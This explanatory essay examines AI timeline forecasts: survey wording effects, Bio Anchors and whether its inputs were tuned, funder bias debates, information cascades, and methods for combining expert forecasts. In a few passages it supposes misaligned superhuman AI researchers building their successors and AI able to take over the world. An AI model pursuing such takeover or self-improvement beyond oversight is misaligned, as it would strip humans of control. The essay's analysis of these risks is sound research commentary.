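The dates don't get steadily later down the table, because the forecasters disagree so much. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues thought that AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks could well arrive before 2028. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave a median of 2050 for a less capable AI, though it has to be on sale and within the cost limit. They answered six months earlier, before METR's report on Anthropic, but that hardly explains a gap of more than twenty years. An easier milestone doesn't explain the earlier date either, since Lifland and colleagues were forecasting the more capable AI.

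### How much the wording matters

Putting several versions of a question to similar people helps show how the wording affects the forecast. In *Forecasting Transformative AI: An Expert Survey*, Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019) asked attendees at three AI conferences in 2018 how much of people's paid work AI could do. The median answer was 21.5% of tasks already and 60% within ten years. Attendees gave AI an even chance of reaching 90% in 25 years and 99% in 50, so raising the milestone from 90% to 99% doubled the wait. These answers are at least consistent, because the last few tasks may well be the hardest.

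The results of a larger survey are much stranger. In late 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in six leading AI venues, about 15% of those they contacted. They asked about human-level AI in two ways:

- 1,714 people gave forecasts for when machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers.
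- 774 people gave forecasts for when machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than human workers.

Respondents to both versions were told to consider what would be feasible, whether or not anyone adopted it, and to ignore work in which being human is itself an advantage, such as jury service. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's three pairs of years and probabilities, then averaged the curves, which involves assumptions of its own. The averaged curve reached 50% in 2047 for tasks and in 2116 for occupations.

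An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task can presumably do every occupation. The forecast date for occupations should therefore be no later than the date for tasks, but it is 69 years later. Similarly, in the experiment about Poland, forecasters gave the more demanding event the higher probability.

Grace and colleagues don't know why the answers differ. Only the people asked about tasks were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Those asked about occupations may have thought more about physical work, or about adoption despite the instructions. They had also just considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and had named a job they expected to be among the last automated. Thinking of a difficult job may make full automation seem further away, much as listing specific causes of death changed people's estimates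 in *Support Theory*.

The gap also appeared in other versions of the survey. In the 2022 version, the forecast was 2060 for tasks and 2164 for occupations. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports the 2016 version, in which 352 researchers took part. The forecast then was 2061 for tasks and 122 years away, or about 2138, for full automation of labour.

Even for the same milestone, the forecast date depends on how the question is asked. In 2023, half the participants named the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of reaching the milestone. The other half gave probabilities for fixed dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years away. For the "every task" milestone, the first group's forecast reached 50% after 17 years and the second group's after 34.

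These differences can decide whether the modest conclusion holds. Suppose it means at least a 10% chance within ten years of the survey, by late 2033. The forecast for tasks meets that standard because it reaches 10% in 2027, but the forecast for occupations doesn't reach 10% until 2037. Someone who quotes only the task forecast is reporting a real result but omitting a contradictory one from the same survey. Nothing in the survey shows which forecast is more accurate, and neither supports the strong conclusion.

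### Swapping one milestone for another

A milestone is easiest to swap when nobody has defined it. Lee (2026), in the Korean-language post *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* ("Can anyone score the AGI 2027 prediction?"), discusses the *State of AI Report 2026*, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich. The last of its nine predictions is simply "AGI 2027". Benaich grades the previous year's predictions every autumn and requires a prediction with several conditions to meet all of them, but "AGI 2027" has none. A year from now, a supporter could argue that it came true by pointing to AI that writes software, and a critic could dispute this by pointing to all the jobs that people still do.

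Amodei's "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things" is only slightly clearer. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* interprets this as requiring, among other things, AI that can fully or almost fully automate both AI research and remote scientific work in most companies and fields. On that reading, proof that AI can write nearly all of a company's code is useful evidence, but not nearly enough to show that the prediction has come true.

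By February 2026 an article in *Nature* was arguing that existing AI already counts as AGI. In the Forethought essay, Ord would set the bar a bit higher but agrees that the question is debatable. He compares AGI to a cloud on a mountainside. Hikers can see it clearly from below, but once inside they can't say exactly when they entered it.

If the *Nature* argument is right, everyone who predicted AGI by 2026 was correct. But Ord's threshold is "civilisational change", and his median date for that is 2038. A correct AGI forecast could therefore give a date twelve years earlier than the event most people wanted to know about.

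Critics also object to assuming that AI's economic effects will arrive as soon as capable AI does. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026) surveyed 69 leading economists, along with AI experts, forecasters and members of the public. In 2025, 62.6% of American adults were working or looking for work. The economists' median forecast for that share in 2050 is 55% if AI progresses rapidly and 59.2% if it progresses slowly, according to InvestmentNews' *Economists expect AI to lift growth, but not transform it* (2026). Semafor's *Expert survey sees higher GDP growth, job losses from AI* (2026) reports that economic growth in the fastest scenarios could reach levels not seen since the Second World War. Those would be large changes, but most adults would still be in the labour force.

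The few dozen Metaculus forecasters who answered similar questions expect more. Five years after AGI, they expect the world economy to grow by 7.4% a year and only about 40% of Americans to have jobs.

In the interview with Wiblin, Ord suggests that even a superintelligent system fresh from a data centre might be like a brilliant new graduate, who would make an excellent junior employee but a poor head of Apple. It would lack the relationships and experience that senior work requires, and running more copies wouldn't give it experience of events that haven't happened yet. Ord thinks this could add a delay of anywhere from six months to 20 years, depending on the job.

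A simple example shows what such a lag does. Suppose AGI has a 50% chance of arriving in the next ten years, spread evenly at 5% a year, and its large effects follow *L* years later. For any lag of up to ten years,

P(large effects within ten years) = 5% × (10 − *L*).

If the effects of AGI lag its arrival by six months, their probability is 47.5%, so confusing AGI with its effects makes little difference. With a lag of five years, the probability is 25%. With a lag of ten years or more, it is zero, so anyone who quotes 50% for the effects is claiming a substantial chance of something their own assumptions rule out.

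### Would the model notice the difference?

Davidson says it would be a problem if the model of repeated attempts gave similar answers for a chess grandmaster program, AGI and superintelligence, and considers whether it would. The formula doesn't describe the milestone, so the forecaster has to account for its difficulty mainly by changing the first-trial probability or the chance that the milestone is impossible.

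Davidson thinks the method is somewhat sensitive to the milestone, because different goals call for different historical comparisons. For instance, the record of technologies that transformed work doesn't help forecast a chess program. But Davidson concedes that small changes in the milestone may not affect these judgements, and that even for large changes the adjustment would be highly subjective.

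If each calendar year counts as one trial, a first-trial probability of 1/300 gives AGI a 2.6% chance of arriving in the ten years from the end of 2026. If a more ambitious milestone deserves 1/600, its chance is 1.5%. The historical comparisons are too imprecise to distinguish a 1/300 milestone from a 1/600 one, so a forecaster who switches from AGI to a harder milestone can easily keep the 2.6% estimate.

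Readers of the report have good reason to treat its AGI forecast as a forecast of *transformative* AI, because Davidson chose 2036 partly so that they could compare the result with Karnofsky's earlier estimate of more than 10% for transformative AI. It isn't obvious whether this makes the forecast date too early or too late. AGI is the easier milestone in that it doesn't have to change the world, but a narrower AI that automated science might change the world before AGI arrives.

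### When the lower milestone is the right one

Proponents can reply that people should forecast the milestone they need to prepare for, even if it is an undemanding one. Ord chose his threshold because most plans to make AI go well have to produce results before AI reaches it. Lifland and colleagues worry about an earlier point. They think companies are not on track to align a superhuman AI researcher, and that using a misaligned one to build its successors would put everyone in an extremely bad position. If they are right, the date when machines can wire a house hardly matters for safety. But that date matters a great deal to someone planning how to retrain electricians, who would be badly misled by a forecast of when superhuman AI researchers will arrive.

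This is a good defence of choosing a low milestone if the forecaster says what the date is for, but it doesn't justify using the date for other purposes.

The other reply is that one milestone will quickly lead to the next, so the choice between them makes little difference. One of the simple models Lifland and colleagues cite, by Tom Davidson, predicts superintelligence in around a year if software improvements alone are enough to cause an intelligence explosion.

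That is a large condition, and AI researchers have doubted such rapid progress. In the survey by Grace and colleagues, the median respondent gave only a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than humans two years after machines could do every task, and a 60% chance after thirty years. The two-year figure was the same in 2016 and 2022. Ord also thinks self-improving AI probably won't cause an intelligence explosion, though he finds one credible.

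Forecasters also set part of the gap by judgement. In January 2026, Lifland put the Automated Coder about a year and a half later than the AI Futures Project's model did, and AI that beats top experts about a year and a half earlier. This made the gap between the two milestones about three years shorter. Lifland's reason was that the model left out the automation of hardware research and of the wider economy. The model does leave these out, but the size of their effect is a guess, and three years is a large change in a forecast covering the next ten years.

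Commenters on Ord's essay argued about the same gap. Ord had given three examples of civilisational change: AI able to take over the world, half of people permanently unemployable, and technological progress at twice its previous rate. One commenter thought the first might come years after the other two. Another replied that by the time AI had brought about the other two, it would be speeding up the conceptual side of AI research more than a hundredfold. At that speed, ten years of human thinking about algorithms would take about five weeks, and a month of retraining might then produce wildly superhuman AI.

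The first commenter answered that AI might do most jobs while still lacking some abilities that original research needs, possibly for several years. A third expected the new algorithms to run out of easy gains until better chips arrived. The speed of the last step therefore depends on missing ideas and limited hardware, which are also what people disagree about when they forecast the date of AGI. Someone who assumes the milestones will come in quick succession needs evidence about both.

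### Raising the bar

People who expect AGI soon have the opposite complaint, that sceptics set a harder milestone whenever AI reaches the last one. If "real" intelligence is always whatever AI can't do yet, AGI can stay decades away however much AI improves. A forecaster can also start with a milestone so demanding that an early date is nearly impossible. Critics say this of a paper that gives transformative AGI less than a 1% chance by 2043.

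Writing the test down in advance makes it harder to change later, though it can still be unclear whether the test has been met. In January 2026, Cotra predicted that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. By the summer she had decided that this prediction had clearly failed, but when she scored it in Planned Obsolescence's *hurtling through 2026* (2026), she found the case more ambiguous than she had assumed.

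The Forecasting Research Institute's definition of AGI compares AI with professionals' performance in 2025. Without that date, the standard for AGI could rise unnoticed as workers got better at their jobs with AI's help.

But a fixed test can become outdated. The Metaculus question on weak AGI dates from 2020 and allows fewer than ten SAT exams in the system's training data. A modern model that has read much of the internet could easily break that rule and so fail to count as "weakly general", even while doing work that few of the people who sat the exam could do. In October 2025 the forecast for this milestone was October 2027, and by mid-2026 it had moved forward by only about six weeks, to an earlier date. Over the same period, the forecast for the harder question, with the model Ferrari, moved from June 2033 to November 2030.

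## Did the frameworks come from people who already expected AI soon, and does it matter?

Most of the people who chose the milestones, units and inputs for the best-known models came from two overlapping groups. These are effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and the rationalist community, which grew up around Yudkowsky's writing. Some critics suspect that these people already expected AI soon and built models that matched that expectation. Yudkowsky instead accuses some of these people of settling on dates that were too late.

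### Who paid for the models, wrote them and checked them

In 2015 the field had very little money. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015) puts the budgets of Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute at about $1 million a year each. By 2022 Open Philanthropy had $20 billion, probably most of the money in the field, according to *Biological Anchors*. Open Philanthropy grew out of GiveWell and now calls itself Coefficient Giving.

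Open Philanthropy also did much of the forecasting itself. Luke Muehlhauser studied AI timelines in 2015 and 2016 to inform its work on AI risk, and it later asked its researcher Cotra for *Bio Anchors*. Davidson wrote the report on semi-informative priors there too, and received comments from Cotra, Karnofsky, Carlsmith and Muehlhauser, as well as from Ord and the philosopher William MacAskill in Oxford. Four university academics reviewed the full report. In 2021 Karnofsky, who co-ran Open Philanthropy, cited several reports as evidence about TAI and disclosed that three of them were its own analyses. Cotra, Davidson and Karnofsky broadly agreed, but all three worked at Open Philanthropy.

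### What they expected beforehand

In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky (2016) put the chance of TAI within 20 years at 10% or more. Davidson chose 2036 partly because of this estimate. Karnofsky was moderately confident that the chance was at least 10% and highly confident that it was at least 1%. He said AI would probably have been a focus of Open Philanthropy's work anyway, but that his view of timelines was important for giving it such high priority. In September of that year, Karnofsky (2016) also wrote that Open Philanthropy deliberately gives major weight to the views of its individual leaders.

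Karnofsky relied heavily on three technical advisers for the 10% estimate: Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt. He described them as close friends he had met through GiveWell and effective altruism, and acknowledged that they were fairly junior and did not represent AI researchers as a whole. With three other researchers, they listed the main unsolved problems in AI. Karnofsky said his estimate would have been well below 10% if the list had been longer and more varied, or if the advisers had given lower probabilities. He also rejected the inference from "I can't prove that the probability is very low" to "the probability is reasonably high".

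Karnofsky's estimate could therefore have come out differently, which counts in its favour. But the people who judged how many problems remained also supplied the probabilities, so the two checks were not independent. He acknowledged that outsiders had little reason to be convinced, because he had formed his view in undocumented conversations.

A 10% chance by 2036 was not an extreme view at the time. In the survey of AI researchers that Karnofsky considered most useful, the median respondent gave a 10% chance that AI could do most human jobs by 2024. But he worried that people who answer such surveys are unusually enthusiastic about AI.

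Clearer evidence that people expected AI soon comes from the Future of Humanity Institute. In 2017 Ord asked eight people there, many of them well known in the field, to draw curves showing their probability of AGI by each year, without seeing one another's. Their medians were 2024, 2032, 2034, 2034, 2034, 2035, 2054 and 2079, and Ord's own was one of the three at 2034. AI researchers surveyed in 2016 gave a combined forecast of 2061 for machines that could do every task. The two groups were forecasting different milestones, but the 27-year gap between 2034 and 2061 is still large.

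The models that followed gave later dates than this. Cotra's median was about 2050, and Davidson's central estimate for 2036 was 8%, slightly below Karnofsky's starting figure. MacAskill recalls that people around Open Philanthropy generally expected AI sooner than the dates in Cotra's report, so her model would not have confirmed their expectations even if they had wanted it to.

### The charge that the dates were too late

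In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, Yudkowsky (December 2025) asked people to refute an account he had been giving in private. He believed that Open Philanthropy and effective altruists, especially in Oxford, had held bad views about when AI would arrive and how likely it was to be disastrous. He also believed that these views controlled funding and that Open Philanthropy promoted them at the expense of saner ones.

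Yudkowsky's main example on timelines was *Bio Anchors*, whose median estimate was thirty years away. His main example on risk was a report by Carlsmith that put the chance of catastrophe at about 5%. He recalled Open Philanthropy staff telling him in person that these reports were representative, and that MIRI's chances of a grant would depend on views like those in the reports.

He said in advance that he would change his mind if he saw evidence that, before ChatGPT came out in late 2022, people who expected AI within thirty years and thought the risk of ruin was above 10% had controlled substantial funding, or that the funder had put its reputation behind their views. Evidence that staff had discussed other views or posted them on a forum would not be enough.

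He also didn't think it helped that the funder had conceded a 10% chance of AGI by 2036. He compared this to a sinking ship where a few passengers have just started listening to someone shouting about lifeboats. A man in an expensive suit then announces that his expert analysis gives a 10% chance of the ship taking on enough water to sink within a week. On this view, the modest conclusion could make people less worried, although proponents present it as a reason to take AI seriously.

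In the comments under *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, Yudkowsky said he thought OpenPhil's staff were sincere, but he suspected they had arrived at whatever opinions best balanced the approving and contemptuous looks they got from people they cared about. He would therefore count only opinions from before ChatGPT, which changed what people could say without losing status.

The replies addressed different parts of the charge:

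- Ord reported the 2017 exercise and concluded that Yudkowsky was wrong about Oxford.
- MacAskill said that many people in 2017, including close advisers to Open Philanthropy, expected AI within 10 to 20 years.
- Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher, saw the reports as honest attempts to put reasoning in public where others could challenge it, though he agreed that the authors' jobs at a large funder complicated matters.
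- titotal objected that nobody can call the forecasts bad before AGI arrives.
- Barnett pointed out that Cotra was forecasting AI that could make the world economy grow by 20% to 30% a year. He still considered a median of about 2050 reasonable for that, and his own was around 2045.

Ord's figures are good evidence about what people in Oxford believed, but private curves don't show who controlled grants. Another participant in the debate recalled that most of the funder's AI safety money went to work on earlier and more dangerous scenarios than Yudkowsky's thresholds, partly because staff thought they could do more good there. Yudkowsky replied that a funder who thinks AI is probably far off but pays for papers just in case tends to get harmful papers. A list of the grants made before late 2022, with the timeline assumed for each, would be better evidence than memory.

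The complaint about publicity is harder to dismiss. One participant remembered a confidential talk in 2018 by people close to Open Philanthropy who took short timelines seriously. They wanted secrecy because they feared others would hear that AI was important but miss the danger. If this was common, the published forecasts were later than what many insiders believed, and a reader who pushed them later still to correct for the authors' enthusiasm would have ended up further from the insiders' views.

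### Always thirty years away

Yudkowsky had raised a related suspicion in 2021. Platt's law, named after the writer Charles Platt, is the claim that people always predict strong AI is about thirty years away. Yudkowsky joked that he could now see which adjustable inputs *Bio Anchors* had used to arrive at thirty years so exactly.

*AI timeline predictions are we getting better* explains that a date like this might appeal to a forecaster because it is near enough for people to care, but the forecaster will have retired before anyone can check it. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, collected 95 predictions and found that the most common wait was somewhat shorter, at 15 to 25 years.

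Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts and non-experts made indistinguishable predictions. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced this second result to a misread spreadsheet. The column they used recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority, not whether an expert had made it, and five people, including the futurist Ray Kurzweil, appeared in both groups. Armstrong then sorted the predictions by who had made them:

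| Who made the prediction | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

The data are sparse, but people who worked on AGI expected it much sooner than AI researchers in general did. They may have known more about it, or chosen the work because they already expected it to succeed.

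Matthew Barnett tested Platt's law on a similar collection of predictions by drawing the thirty-year line through a chart of them, and thought it fitted fairly well. Karnofsky objected that people overlook outliers when they judge a chart by eye. Barnett then fitted a trend line, which matched the law poorly and implied that a forecast made in 2020 would be more than thirty years out, though he noted that outliers strongly affect this kind of fit. In recent surveys of AI researchers, the forecast wait for machines that can do every task also changed, falling from 45 years in 2016 to 38 in 2022 and 24 in 2023.

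Karnofsky also answered that *Bio Anchors* did not automatically produce a forecast of thirty years. His own median was forty years away, and several people he knew had used the model and arrived at fifteen years or less. He also thought "a few decades" had long been a good forecast. If TAI arrives in 2040, everyone who said "thirty years" between 2000 and 2020 will have been right to within ten years.

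This is a good defence of any single forecast, but not of someone who had said "thirty years" every year since 1960, because that person's forecast would clearly not depend on evidence. The law describes forecasts by different people at different times, so it can't show that Cotra's forecast ignored the evidence.

### When does a model's origin matter?

Rejecting a claim merely because of where it came from is the genetic fallacy. A proof is valid if every step holds, even if the mathematician wanted the theorem to be true. Much of the forecasting work can be checked in a similar way. Anyone can test Davidson's formula, look up the growth in AI papers or question the comparison with past technologies.

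A framework's origins matter for the parts that readers cannot check. Davidson set the weights on years, researchers and compute by intuition, and says other people using the framework would get different results. Numbers chosen this way rest only on the judgement of the person who chose them, so it is fair to ask what shaped that judgement.

An analyst's prior expectations can change how much their report should affect your view. Suppose you are 50% confident that the evidence supports a substantial chance of TAI within twenty years. If it does, a neutral analyst would say so 80% of the time, and if it doesn't, they would still say so 20% of the time. Hearing them say so should raise your confidence to 80%. For an analyst who already expects TAI soon, those rates would be 90% and 60%, so the same report should raise your confidence only to 60%. If either analyst reports that the evidence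 doesn't support it, your confidence should fall to 20%.

If researchers or their funder already expected AI soon, a result that supports that view is weaker evidence for it, but that is no reason to believe the opposite. Davidson's 8% deserves some extra weight because it was lower than the funder's leader had estimated.

### Who stays to argue

The forecaster Nuño Sempere worries less about individual bias than about which arguments get developed. A small, intelligent community has spent years producing arguments about AGI, and no comparable group has spent years looking for arguments against them. People who find the idea absurd usually move on to other work. As a result, the arguments a newcomer meets are more polished than the objections to them.

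Members of Sempere's forecasting group compared this to Christian apologetics, where far more people work full time on defending the faith than on rebutting it. They also noted that defenders of evolution once had a similar collection of ready answers to creationists, and were right. Selection therefore makes winning the arguments weak evidence for a side's position, whether or not that position is correct. Sempere acknowledged that his complaint was partly a reaction to views that perhaps nobody holds any more.

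Asking experts has the same problem. A commenter on *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* (Clarke, 2022) pointed out that 70% of philosophers of religion accept or lean towards theism, compared with 16% of all respondents to the same survey. The specialists know the arguments best, but many chose the subject because they already believed in God.

### How ten opinions become a hundred

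Clarke suspected that everyone's knowledge of timelines came from the same ten or so people. If listeners treat each repetition as a new opinion, the whole community becomes too confident. One commenter described asking about a dozen people in 2018 why they thought AI would soon reach a certain threshold. They cited smart people they trusted, who had heard it from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, so the dozen opinions were really one. About a year later, Hassabis turned out to be right.

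Economists call this an information cascade, and it can happen even when everyone behaves sensibly. Suppose people take turns guessing whether a claim is true. Each has a private clue that is right two-thirds of the time and can hear all the earlier guesses. If the first two people agree, the third and everyone after should follow them, even if their own clues point the other way. If the first two disagree, their guesses cancel out and the process starts again. The crowd ends up agreeing on the wrong answer one time in five, however many people join it. If 101 people voted on their private clues alone, the majority would be wrong less than one time in a thousand.

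In October 2022, 91 users of two forums popular with effective altruists and rationalists said whose views on AI timelines they relied on most. They most often named themselves or Ajeya Cotra, each at least twice as often as anyone else, followed by Kokotajlo, Christiano, Yudkowsky and Karnofsky (Clarke 2023, *Deference on AI timelines*).

The respondents chose to take part, and some may have claimed independence because it sounds better. Independence is also a matter of degree. Someone who spends half an hour putting their own numbers into *Bio Anchors* has an independent forecast in one sense, but still relies on Cotra for the model's structure.

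The survey supports the suspicion that many forecasts shared a source, but it does not show that deference made them earlier. In 2022 the person respondents most often deferred to was best known for a forecast centred on 2050, so deferring to her could easily have made a forecast later.

### Could someone have tuned the inputs?

Even an honest forecaster can get whatever date they find reasonable from a model with many uncertain inputs. *Biological Anchors* notes that Cotra's estimates of the compute needed span seventeen orders of magnitude, yet four of her six methods give dates within twenty years of 2050, roughly the date Metaculus and AI researchers had already given. Either many methods were right, or people knew before they started what answer would seem sensible.

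A commenter on the 2026 Astral Codex Ten review suggested, without claiming to know, that social pressure might have more or less settled the date in advance. In that case, a correct figure for algorithmic progress would only have led Cotra to adjust other inputs to keep a date that sounded reasonable. She later moved her forecast earlier, as opinion around her was also shifting that way, and said the change came mostly from thinking and conversation rather than from events.

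Scott Alexander replied that looking into the details had made him believe this less. He said Cotra had used the only existing study of algorithmic progress, and even if she had rounded its result the other way, her date would still have been far too late. The commenter answered that her later update changed about five other things, all of which brought the date closer, so she had plenty of room to choose. Both points are fair. The commenter showed that Cotra could have tuned the model, but admitted having no proof that she did.

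One sign of bias would be a series of judgement calls that all push the date the same way. Six of Cotra's can be checked:

| Cotra's choice | Effect on the date |
|---|---|
| A model needs ten times the brain's computation | Later |
| The lifetime anchor rises from 10^24 to 10^28 FLOP | Later |
| Algorithms improve more slowly than the study had measured | Later |
| Spending grows more slowly after 2025 than the trend | Later |
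| Chip prices fall faster than they recently had | Earlier |
| An argument for an upper bound becomes a central estimate | Later |

Five of the six choices make the date later, which fits Yudkowsky's accusation better than the usual one. Over thirty years, and ignoring the limits Cotra set, the choice about algorithms lowers effective compute by about three orders of magnitude, while the choice about chips raises it by about one. But the pattern is suggestive at most, because Cotra gave reasons for these choices, and even if each were a coin toss, at least five of the six would fall on the same side 22% of the time.

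Another sign is that outsiders get different dates from the same model. Kokotajlo replaced Cotra's inputs with ones he thought more accurate and got a median of around 2030. Alexander got 2065, and superforecasters' inputs gave about 2090. Yudkowsky asked Kokotajlo why, if the same method could give 2030 or 2050, people didn't admit that the intuition came first. Kokotajlo answered that working with the model had changed his intuitions, though he agreed that people often fit models to what they already believe.

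A sixty-year range shows that the inputs matter more than the framework, but it doesn't show whose inputs are biased. The superforecasters were further from the AI community, but they also knew less about AI. To separate prejudice from knowledge, someone would have to compare each group's inputs with what later happened to chip prices, spending and algorithms. Forecasters could make it much harder to tune the inputs toward a date they already expect by writing down each input, with the reason for it, before calculating the date.

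## Does averaging over disagreeing experts avoid the hidden assumptions?

Every argument so far requires someone to choose a unit, a range or a set of inputs, but Toby Ord's seems not to. In the essay Forethought published in March 2026, he argues that if well-informed people have disagreed for years about when TAI will arrive, that is itself a reason to spread belief over many years. A reader who accepts this has to decide which people are worth listening to, but not how much compute TAI takes.

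Ord gives two arguments. First, anyone with a narrow range of dates must think it very unlikely that the people outside that range see things more clearly, yet between two equally good judges, each sees more clearly about half the time. Second, the experts come from different fields, and no single person can assess everything they know.

His other argument is that many experts are very unsure themselves, including those known for short timelines. Kokotajlo forecasts a 28% chance that AI matching top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks will arrive in the current US presidential term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after and 24% later. Ord also reproduces a 2023 collection of leading TAI forecasts, in which every 80% interval is at least 50 years wide.

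Ord's forecast for TAI has a median of 2038 and an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years. He gives TAI about a 1 in 5 chance of coming within five years, so he thinks a book that needs five years to have an effect keeps about 80% of its value. A straight line between the five-year figure and the median implies about 40% within ten years. The forecast is Ord's own judgement of what the experts' disagreement warrants, not a calculation from a list of experts.

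Both arguments have limits. Experts may not stay unsure. In the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo's 80% interval for the Automated Coder, admittedly a narrower milestone, was only a little over three years wide. Ord also suspects that much of the disagreement comes from people describing different parts of similar distributions. One person stresses that TAI could arrive within a few years, another that ten to twenty years is more likely, and both statements are true of Ord's own forecast. To the extent that he is right, the experts agree and the first argument is weaker.

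### How to combine forecasts

Ord remarks that you could do a lot worse than a mixture of three forecasts from 2023, by Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil. To make a mixture, give each expert a weight, with the weights adding up to 1, and take the weighted average of their probabilities for each year:

P(TAI by year *t*) = *w*₁ × *P*₁(*t*) + *w*₂ × *P*₂(*t*) + …

This is the forecast of someone who picks one expert at random, using the weights as chances, and then believes that expert completely.

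The variance of a mixture, a measure of its width, is the average of the experts' own variances plus the variance of their mean dates. Ord's first argument is about the variance of the mean dates, and his second is about the experts' own variances. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that, across all their questions, about half of the total variation came from uncertainty within each expert and about half from disagreement between experts. If the same were true of the variance in TAI dates, the mixture's standard deviation would be about 1.4 times a typical expert's.

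But a wide forecast can still give the next ten years almost any probability. Suppose three experts give TAI within a decade 70%, 40% and 10%. With equal weights, the mixture gives 40%. Now suppose the organiser also invites three like-minded colleagues of the first expert:

(4 × 70% + 40% + 10%) / 6 = 55%.

The average forecast for TAI within a decade has gone from unlikely to likely, though nobody has learned anything about AI. If the organiser had invited three colleagues of the third expert instead, the average would have been 25%.

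The method of averaging is a further choice. Instead of averaging the experts' probabilities, some forecasters multiply their odds and take the root (the geometric mean). For the three experts above, this gives 36% instead of 40%. The choice matters far more when one expert's probability is close to zero. Demski's original 60% for AI far beyond human ability by about 2030 and Tsvi's 1% average to 30.5%, but the geometric mean of their odds gives 11%. If Tsvi had said 0.001%, the ordinary average would still be 30%, while the geometric mean would give 0.4%. Ordinary averaging, which Ord's mixture uses, therefore gives a very confident sceptic little more influence than a moderately confident one.

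### When do four experts count as one?

Whether to count the first expert's colleagues depends on how they arrived at 70%. If all four studied the evidence separately, their agreement means something. If three of them got the figure from the first, they add nothing. For cases in between, there is a standard formula. If *n* equally reliable people make errors with a correlation of *ρ* between any two of them, their average is as accurate as the average of

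*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *ρ*)

independent people. With a correlation of 0.5, the four colleagues are worth 1.6 independent experts. Giving them that much weight in the example produces 45%.

Large panels also help less than their size suggests. If experts' errors have a correlation of 0.3, a panel of 277 is about as informative as 3.3 independent experts, and doubling its size would hardly change that. Nobody can directly measure this correlation for TAI forecasts until TAI arrives, because the errors are unknown before then.

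There are reasons to suspect that it is high. Cotra and Kokotajlo are two of the three people in Ord's suggested mixture. Both were among the people whom respondents to Clarke's 2022 survey most often relied on, and Kokotajlo once made a forecast by putting his own inputs into Cotra's model. Averaging cancels errors only if they point in different directions. If every expert spreads belief over compute and this makes each forecast ten points too high, the average is also ten points too high. The average still depends on the compute assumption, but a reader who sees only the average can't identify it.

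One commenter under Ord's essay tries to limit this problem by publishing probabilities close to what they would believe without deferring to anyone. They put about a 50% chance on AI research being fully automated within five years, and say that taking other people's views into account would make the forecast somewhat wider and the median later. This is the right kind of forecast to put into a mixture, but readers usually can't tell whether an expert's forecast already takes other people's views into account.

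### What different panels expect

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is the most careful attempt to choose experts before hearing their answers. In a survey published in June 2026, LEAP asked whether most of its panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, meaning AI that outdoes strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave this an 80% chance. Assuming it happens this century, the experts' median forecast was a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. The superforecasters gave similar answers.

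Multiplied by the 80%, the experts' figures become roughly 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. If the 20% is spread evenly over the years to 2039, the chance within the next ten years is about 15%. Kokotajlo's figures add up to 76% by January 2037, and they are for a more capable AI. Murphy and colleagues likewise found that the vast majority of the panel's forecasts fell far short of what the heads of AI companies were warning about.

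LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) lists 277 experts: 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 researchers at think tanks. That is a reasonable mix, but a panel with twice as many computer scientists or no think-tank researchers would also be reasonable.

The choice of group can matter a great deal even when everyone answers the same question. The institute asked when AI would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours. The median answer was 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2037 among the public. Since the superforecasters gave an earlier date than the experts, adding outsiders to a panel doesn't necessarily make its forecast later.

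The panel's averages also look different from its medians. On a scale that ranks technologies by impact, the experts gave an average probability of 24% that AI will be comparable by 2040 to a "technology of the millennium", such as agriculture, and 11% that it will reach the level above, which includes the rise of humans. That adds up to 35% for something at least as important as agriculture, while the same experts' medians imply only about 20% for AGI by 2039. These answers may be consistent, because AI could have that much impact without meeting the definition of AGI. But a few very high answers can also raise an average without moving the median, and someone who wants a higher number can choose the average.

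The gap is even wider between people inside an AI company and people outside it. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compared Anthropic's staff with US adults. It found that 91% of the staff expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the adults. Over half of the staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of US workers.

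A Korean-language summary of the study, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), reports 1,334 staff and 10,980 adults, the latter from an opt-in online panel. About 45% of the combined group expects a Nobel-level AI by 2030 if every respondent counts equally, and 65% if each group counts equally.

The adults could also answer "don't know", and between 12% and 21% did so, depending on the question. Sacher and colleagues left those answers out, which is common in surveys. Counting these adults as not expecting the discovery would have lowered the 39% to between 31% and 34%. An argument based on broad uncertainty shouldn't leave them out without saying so.

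It's hard to say how much extra weight to give the staff's views. The two groups had similar views of what AI can do now, and in both, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment. According to the Korean summary, the researchers think the groups differ mainly in their experience of AI. Of the staff, 59% say AI cuts the time for a task to a quarter or less, compared with 26% of US adults who use AI at work. The staff may therefore have better evidence, but their views may also differ because they chose to work for a company whose head expects very powerful AI soon, and the survey can't separate the two explanations.

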